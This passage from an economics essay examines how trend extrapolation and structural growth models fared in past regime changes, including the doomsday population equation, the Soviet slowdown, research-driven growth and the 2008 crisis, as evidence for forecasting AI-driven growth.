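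This defence has limits, because writing down a model exposes its assumptions, but critics still have to think of the mechanisms it leaves out. Klein's colleagues could inspect every equation of the Wharton model before 1973, but few of them thought to ask about energy. Modellers can also protect a favourite conclusion by adjusting other parameters whenever a test goes badly. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that fitting growth models to history is often little more than curve fitting, and that economists still disagree about which model best explains why some countries grow faster than others.

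But some assumptions can be tested now. Jones and Tonetti's faster case, in which machines across the whole economy improve like computers, has growth of 4.7 percent at the start of the simulation, around 2020. That is more than twice the long-run trend, and machines have evidently not been improving that fast so far. This doesn't refute the model, because Jones and Tonetti present the case as an extreme, but a forecaster who uses its figure of 13 percent for 2040 has to explain when the faster improvement will begin.

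The disagreement about robots is also about timing. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classrooms for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Observers can check this directly by watching who does the work, whereas a small change in GDP growth might take decades to detect.

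## How both kinds of forecast fared in past regime changes

Forecasters have to choose between a trend and a structural model before anyone can observe machines taking over human work. Their main evidence is how the two kinds of forecast performed in past regime changes.

### Comparing the two kinds of error

Someone who extends a trend is wrong by the size of any shift in growth that the trend misses. A structural forecast can be wrong in two ways. It can lean systematically in one direction, for instance because the model leaves out a mechanism, which is bias, and it can miss in either direction because the parameters are uncertain, which is imprecision. If errors are squared, so that large ones count for more, then

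expected squared error = bias² + imprecision²

Suppose a regime change would add 10 percentage points to growth, and a structural forecast is typically off by 4 points whether or not the change happens. Its expected squared error is then 16. The trend forecast is exactly right without the change and 10 points too low with it, so its expected squared error is 100 times the probability of the change. The structural forecast is better once that probability exceeds 16 percent.

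This threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the structural forecast is also biased by 3 points, its expected squared error is 25 and the threshold rises to 25 percent. If it is unbiased but the change would add only 5 points, the threshold is 64 percent.

The example also assumes that the forecaster can tell whether the change is happening. A forecaster who must commit in advance and treats the change as certain will forecast 10 points too high if it never comes. The structural forecast then beats the trend only if the change is at least 58 percent likely.

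A better method is to multiply the extra growth in the structural forecast by the probability of the change. Compared with the trend forecast, this lowers the expected squared error from 50 to 29 if the probability is 50 percent, but only from 10 to 9.2 if it is 10 percent. The weighted forecast beats the trend at any probability, as long as the structural model's typical error, including bias, is smaller than the shift.

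So it matters how far off structural models have been in new regimes, compared with the size of the shifts. Only forecasts made before a shift can measure this properly, because an economist who explains it afterwards can choose the mechanism that fits.

### The end of hyperbolic population growth

The best-known failure of a growth curve reached its deadline in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

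population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve becomes infinite late in 2026. The three worked in electrical engineering and had no economic model, but they gave a reason for the curve's shape. Animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural limits better and grow faster.

It is unclear how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant their doomsday forecast. The population biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the predicted date, Friday 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, says von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly broke character. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks von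 Foerster expected societies to regulate their populations before that date.

The formula is still a good test of extrapolation. The table, in billions of people, compares it with a simpler rule that keeps population growing at its 1950s rate of 1.82 percent a year. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) provides the simpler rule's starting point and the actual figures up to 1990. The later actual figures are United Nations estimates.

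| Year | Hyperbola | Constant growth from 1960 | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

For 30 years, population ran slightly ahead of the hyperbola. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, but the hyperbola did not overestimate population until the 1990s, after which its error grew very quickly.

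Constant growth was closer in every row. This was partly luck, because actual growth was slightly above 1.82 percent at first and well below it later. The same rule did badly in the previous regime. A forecaster who extended the 1800–1850 growth rate would have predicted 2.3 billion people for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues put the uncertainty of their date at 5.5 years either way. That range assumes that population really follows such a curve, and even then it may be too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that their forecast was fairly safe because it reached only 4 percent beyond the period covered by their data. That was true in calendar time, but the forecast had population rising from 3 billion to infinity over those years.

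Basic knowledge of human reproduction would have been enough to reject the formula's later values. For 2020 it implies population growth of 14 percent a year, which would require every woman between 15 and 49 to have a baby about every 20 months.

Von Foerster and colleagues identified family size as the variable that would end the trend. They wanted families to average just over two children, expected this to be extraordinarily difficult to achieve, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes as possible means. The world average is now about 2.2 children per woman, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Demographers call this fall from high to low birth rates the demographic transition.

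Physicists are still fitting curves to population. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* replaces the hyperbola with a curve that peaks in 2030. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age, expects the peak in the 2080s. Population data should easily distinguish the two forecasts within ten years.

### Kremer's mechanism and its repair

Kremer supplied the hyperbola's missing economic model, in which more people produce more ideas and better technology feeds more people. In his data, which start a million years ago, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year. At today's 8 billion, this relationship implies growth of about 4.2 percent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 percent.

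The simple mechanism therefore failed in the same way as the fitted curve, and Kremer could see this by 1993. World population growth had slipped from 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 1.8 percent in the 1980s, while population rose by over half. His preferred break test found little evidence of a change in 1970, but he still believed there had been one because he knew its cause. Rising incomes had pushed growth below the line, and there had been no great war or epidemic to explain it.

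He then built a fuller model in which population growth rises with income in poor countries and falls with it in rich ones, so population growth eventually declines as incomes rise. Birth rates in rich countries had already been falling for a century, so the model explained their decline after the fact. It also forecast a decline in world population growth, which has roughly halved since. But the forecast gave no date, and demographers who had never seen the model expected the same decline.

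Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why the failure could be diagnosed so precisely. From about 1880, extra output in the leading economies made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. This broke the link from output to population, and the remaining feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating. Models that keep the link therefore predict faster growth than those economies have had since 1900.

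Davidson concludes that the model can be trusted only where output creates more researchers, and that AI systems could restore this link. A defender could defend almost any failed model by limiting it to the period in which it worked. This defense is stronger than most because births are recorded separately from growth, so someone who didn't know whether growth had slowed could still see from birth records that richer parents were having fewer children.

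The link from people to ideas is harder to check. Kremer's best evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had better technology. If size had made no difference, the chance of the four regions ranking in order of size would have been 1 in 24.

The model does less well on quantities. When Kremer set its one free parameter to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the model predicted about a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The order also has other explanations. Davidson mentions that Eurasia may have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia.

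### Soviet growth

Around 1960, Americans and Russians both extrapolated a trend of the Soviet Union catching up with the United States. CIA director Allen Dulles warned that the gap would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev predicted that his country would overtake America in output per person by about 1970. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg 2014) reproduces these forecasts and the CIA's later growth estimates.

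A June 1960 headline reported a CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow by 80 percent in ten years, or about 6 percent a year. The CIA's 1990 estimates imply that national income grew by 61 percent over those ten years, so if the forecast referred to national income, it was too high by a little over one percentage point a year. Growth then fell to 3.0 percent a year in the early 1970s and 1.8 percent in the early 1980s.

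Some of the error came from the data. In 1967 the CIA estimated that growth in the early 1950s had been 6.8 percent, but in 1990 it put the figure at 4.9 percent. Anyone who extended the trend in 1960 was therefore relying on a growth rate that later proved too high.

Trend forecasts did better when forecasters updated them. Judged against the 1990 estimates, a forecast that growth would stay at its 1956–60 rate would have been too high by an average of 2.2 percentage points over the next 25 years. Forecasting that growth in each five-year period would match the previous five years would have been too high by an average of only 0.7 points. Trachtenberg shows that specialists did update their forecasts. By 1966 they were calling the slowdown well known, which contradicts the later complaint that economists had missed it. Many were still too optimistic after updating, and when the CIA predicted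 growth of only 2 percent, most analysts doubted that it would fall so far.

Weitzman (1970) gave the leading structural explanation in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*. The Soviet Union was adding machines and buildings much faster than workers, and Weitzman estimated that capital was a poor substitute for labour, with an elasticity of substitution well below one. *Production Functions Estimates for Soviet Industry and Some Implications* derives that extra capital raises output by less and less in such an economy.

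Suppose capital per worker grows by 6 percent a year and capital initially accounts for half of output. The table shows how many percentage points this adds to annual growth of output per worker.

| Elasticity of substitution | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With an elasticity of 0.4, growth fades even though investment and technology follow the same path as before. The forecast in the first row is the same as that of a constant trend, so a structural model with the wrong elasticity would have been no more accurate than the trend.

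Weitzman was explaining data from the 1950s and 1960s, but his estimate implied that growth would keep falling if capital kept growing faster than the workforce. Most of the decline did come after 1970. Of the Soviet work, his estimate comes closest to a successful structural forecast.

Easterly and Fischer confirmed the explanation with data up to 1987 in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995). They found that technology had improved at a constant rate while the return on additional capital fell. Japan and South Korea had relied just as heavily on capital accumulation without the same slowdown. Easterly and Fischer attributed the difference to the Soviet Union's lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labor.

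By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and its economic decline was still hard to explain. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's statistics that changed their results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but still found a low elasticity with a modified model.

Other economists fitted an equation with an elasticity of one to the Soviet data and attributed the slowdown to fading technical progress. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen blames disastrous investment decisions made after surplus rural labour ran out, and the diversion of research to the military, rather than diminishing returns to capital.

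Growth fell in all these accounts, but they imply different remedies. If Allen is right, better investment and more civilian research could have revived growth, whereas if Weitzman is right, the country would have needed more workers or ways to replace them. Weitzman could therefore be right about the direction of growth even if his mechanism was wrong. No version of the mechanism predicts the collapse of 1991, which also surprised nearly everyone extending trends.

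### Researchers and growth after 1950

In the case closest to automated research, the trend did better than the structural models. The first models of growth through research, published around 1990, assumed that a given number of researchers raises technology by the same percentage every year, regardless of past discoveries. In the idea production function, β is then zero and λ is one, so with five times as many researchers, technology should grow five times as fast.

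Chad Jones checked this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. If growth had been 2 percent in 1950, these models would have predicted about 10 percent by 1987, but actual growth was no faster than before.

The structural models were off by about 8 points even without a regime change, while a straight line drawn through past GDP would have been nearly right. Readers could have refuted the models on the day they appeared, since most of the data had been public for years.

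Jones repaired the equation by letting β be positive, so that ideas become harder to find. A fivefold increase over 37 years is growth of about 4.4 percent a year. If λ/β is one half, technology grows steadily at 2.2 percent. The ratio was chosen to make the equation fit, so the good fit is no evidence that the repaired equation can forecast.

Kremer, who had seen an early version of the argument, thought β might still be zero, because growth of income per person had risen from 0.5 to 2 percent a year over the nineteenth century and temporary factors might have held it back after 1950. The original assumption seems to fit the data tolerably over two centuries but very poorly over the four decades that Jones examined.

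Davidson also describes a rival repair, a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which additional research leads to more firms, which spread the research more thinly, so growth stays constant. Davidson doubts it because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth. The two repairs explain the past similarly but imply different effects from adding a large number of researchers.

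Estimates of λ/β also depend on the regime. Kremer used the long history of population and modern productivity growth to estimate a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, a ratio of 2. Bloom and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.32 for the modern US economy. Much of the gap arises because Kremer counted everyone as a potential inventor, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured research effort, which has grown much faster than population. In the earlier example of automated research, growth accelerates without limit if the ratio is above two thirds, so it would do so under Kremer's estimate but not under the modern one.

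### The slowdown that Fernald and Jones expected

The repaired equation produced a forecast that differed from the trend. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Chad Jones attributed more than three quarters of US growth since 1950 to rising education and a rising share of people doing research. Neither can rise forever, so they expected growth to slow at some point. If both stopped rising and the other sources contributed as before, growth in output per person would eventually fall from 2 percent a year to less than 0.5 percent.

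They allowed that China and India might delay or reverse this by supplying the world with more researchers for several decades, and that AI might do so by replacing some human workers and raising growth. The same mechanism could therefore lead to slower or faster growth than the trend, depending on research input. Davidson came to a similar view in 2021, partly because the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century.

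So far the slowdown is hard to see, since US output per person grew by roughly 1.8 percent a year between 2014 and 2024. But the condition for a slowdown had not been met either, because spending on research and development rose from about 2.7 percent of US GDP in 2014 to about 3.4 percent in 2022.

Even if the research share had stopped rising in 2014, GDP data could not yet show which forecast was right. In the earlier example, growth eventually falls from 2 to 0.5 percent after the share stops rising, but if λ is 1 and β is 2, it still averages about 1.8 percent over the first ten years. The 0.2-point difference from the original rate is far too small to detect in that time.

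Fernald and Jones's forecast has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. AI may prevent a clear test, because if it does much of the research in the 2030s, nobody will know how much growth would have slowed without it.

### Forecasting contests and the crisis of 2008

Economists can score few forecasts of long-run growth. They can score far more in short-run macroeconomics, where they can compare forecasts from central banks' DSGE models with those from statistical models and naive rules every quarter.

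Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak ran such a comparison in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010). They used only the data forecasters would have had at the time, from the early 1990s onwards. A standard DSGE model was competitive with a statistical model and with the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's own staff, but all three were very poor at predicting inflation and GDP growth, and did little better than predicting the same number every time.

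Edge and Gürkaynak did not take this as evidence against the model. A good central bank counteracts any rise in inflation that it can foresee, so only unforeseeable changes remain. A correct model would then forecast no better than a constant, and the same is true of many wrong models. They concluded that forecasting success in such a calm period is a bad way to choose between models. Success in forecasting a century of steady growth is likewise a bad way to choose between them.

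The 2008 financial crisis ended the calm. US GDP fell at an annual rate of about 8.5 percent in the last quarter of that year, which neither the standard DSGE models nor the usual statistical models had forecast a year earlier. The standard DSGE models left out banks and the risk that borrowers would default, much as Klein's had left out energy before 1973.

Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide examined the episode in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (2013) and in later work with Marc Giannoni. They used a DSGE model with financial frictions, a type developed before the crisis, in which firms pay more to borrow when lenders think they may default. Given the jump in borrowing costs in late 2008, the model predicted a sharp contraction followed by only a modest fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened.

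This result has two limits. Del Negro and Schorfheide chose the model after the crisis, when they already knew that finance had been the problem. The model also predicted only what would follow once the financial stress was visible in the data, not the crisis itself.

In a further study with Raiden Hasegawa, they compared models with and without financial frictions from 1992 to 2011. The model with frictions forecast better during financial distress and worse in calm periods. A forecaster who chose between them on their record up to 2006 would have had a reason to drop financial frictions, the mechanism that mattered in 2008. They combined the two models and shifted the weight between them as recent forecasts succeeded or failed, which improved the combined forecasts in real time.

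For automated research, the equivalent of borrowing costs would be a measure of how much research is done by machines, such as OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays. A structural model that takes such a measure as an input can respond before GDP does. But the accuracy of recent GDP forecasts would be a poor guide to weighting the two models, because their forecasts would differ too little in the early years.

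### How much these cases can support

The few cases overlap. Von Foerster and Kremer studied largely the same population history, and the work of Jones and of Fernald and Jones concerns the same equation. A generous count gives five episodes: the demographic transition, the Soviet slowdown, the growth in researchers after 1950, the expected US slowdown and the 2008 crisis. The US slowdown is undecided. Trend forecasts did better in some of the other four, and structural models did better in the rest. Even if structural models had done better in all four, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if the two methods were equally good.

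These cases are also far from a random sample. People remember the doomsday equation because it was so wrong and because its predicted date was a Friday the thirteenth. Few people write about a forecaster who correctly predicted 2 percent growth in 1960, so the list probably makes trends look worse than they are. Selection also makes structural models look better. Weitzman's low elasticity estimate became well known after Soviet growth had faded, while models that implied a Soviet recovery are easy to forget.

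The more serious gap is that none of the five cases was a lasting acceleration. In each, growth slowed, collapsed, or stayed the same despite expectations that it would change. Forecasts of AI-driven growth concern a possible acceleration, and the main precedent for that is the Industrial Revolution.

The English economist Thomas Malthus made a famous structural forecast early in the Industrial Revolution. In 1798 he argued that population would always grow until it had used up any gain in food production, so most people would stay poor. His mechanism describes the preceding centuries well, but it failed over the next century, as British incomes rose for generations while the population multiplied. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend of almost no growth in living standards would have made the same mistake.

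Davidson discusses a model by his colleague David Roodman that relies on the same feedback as Kremer's and is fitted to 12,000 years of data. Although the model was built with hindsight, Roodman found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than it would have predicted. If the feedback still works, the model predicts that annual growth will first exceed 30 percent around 2043.
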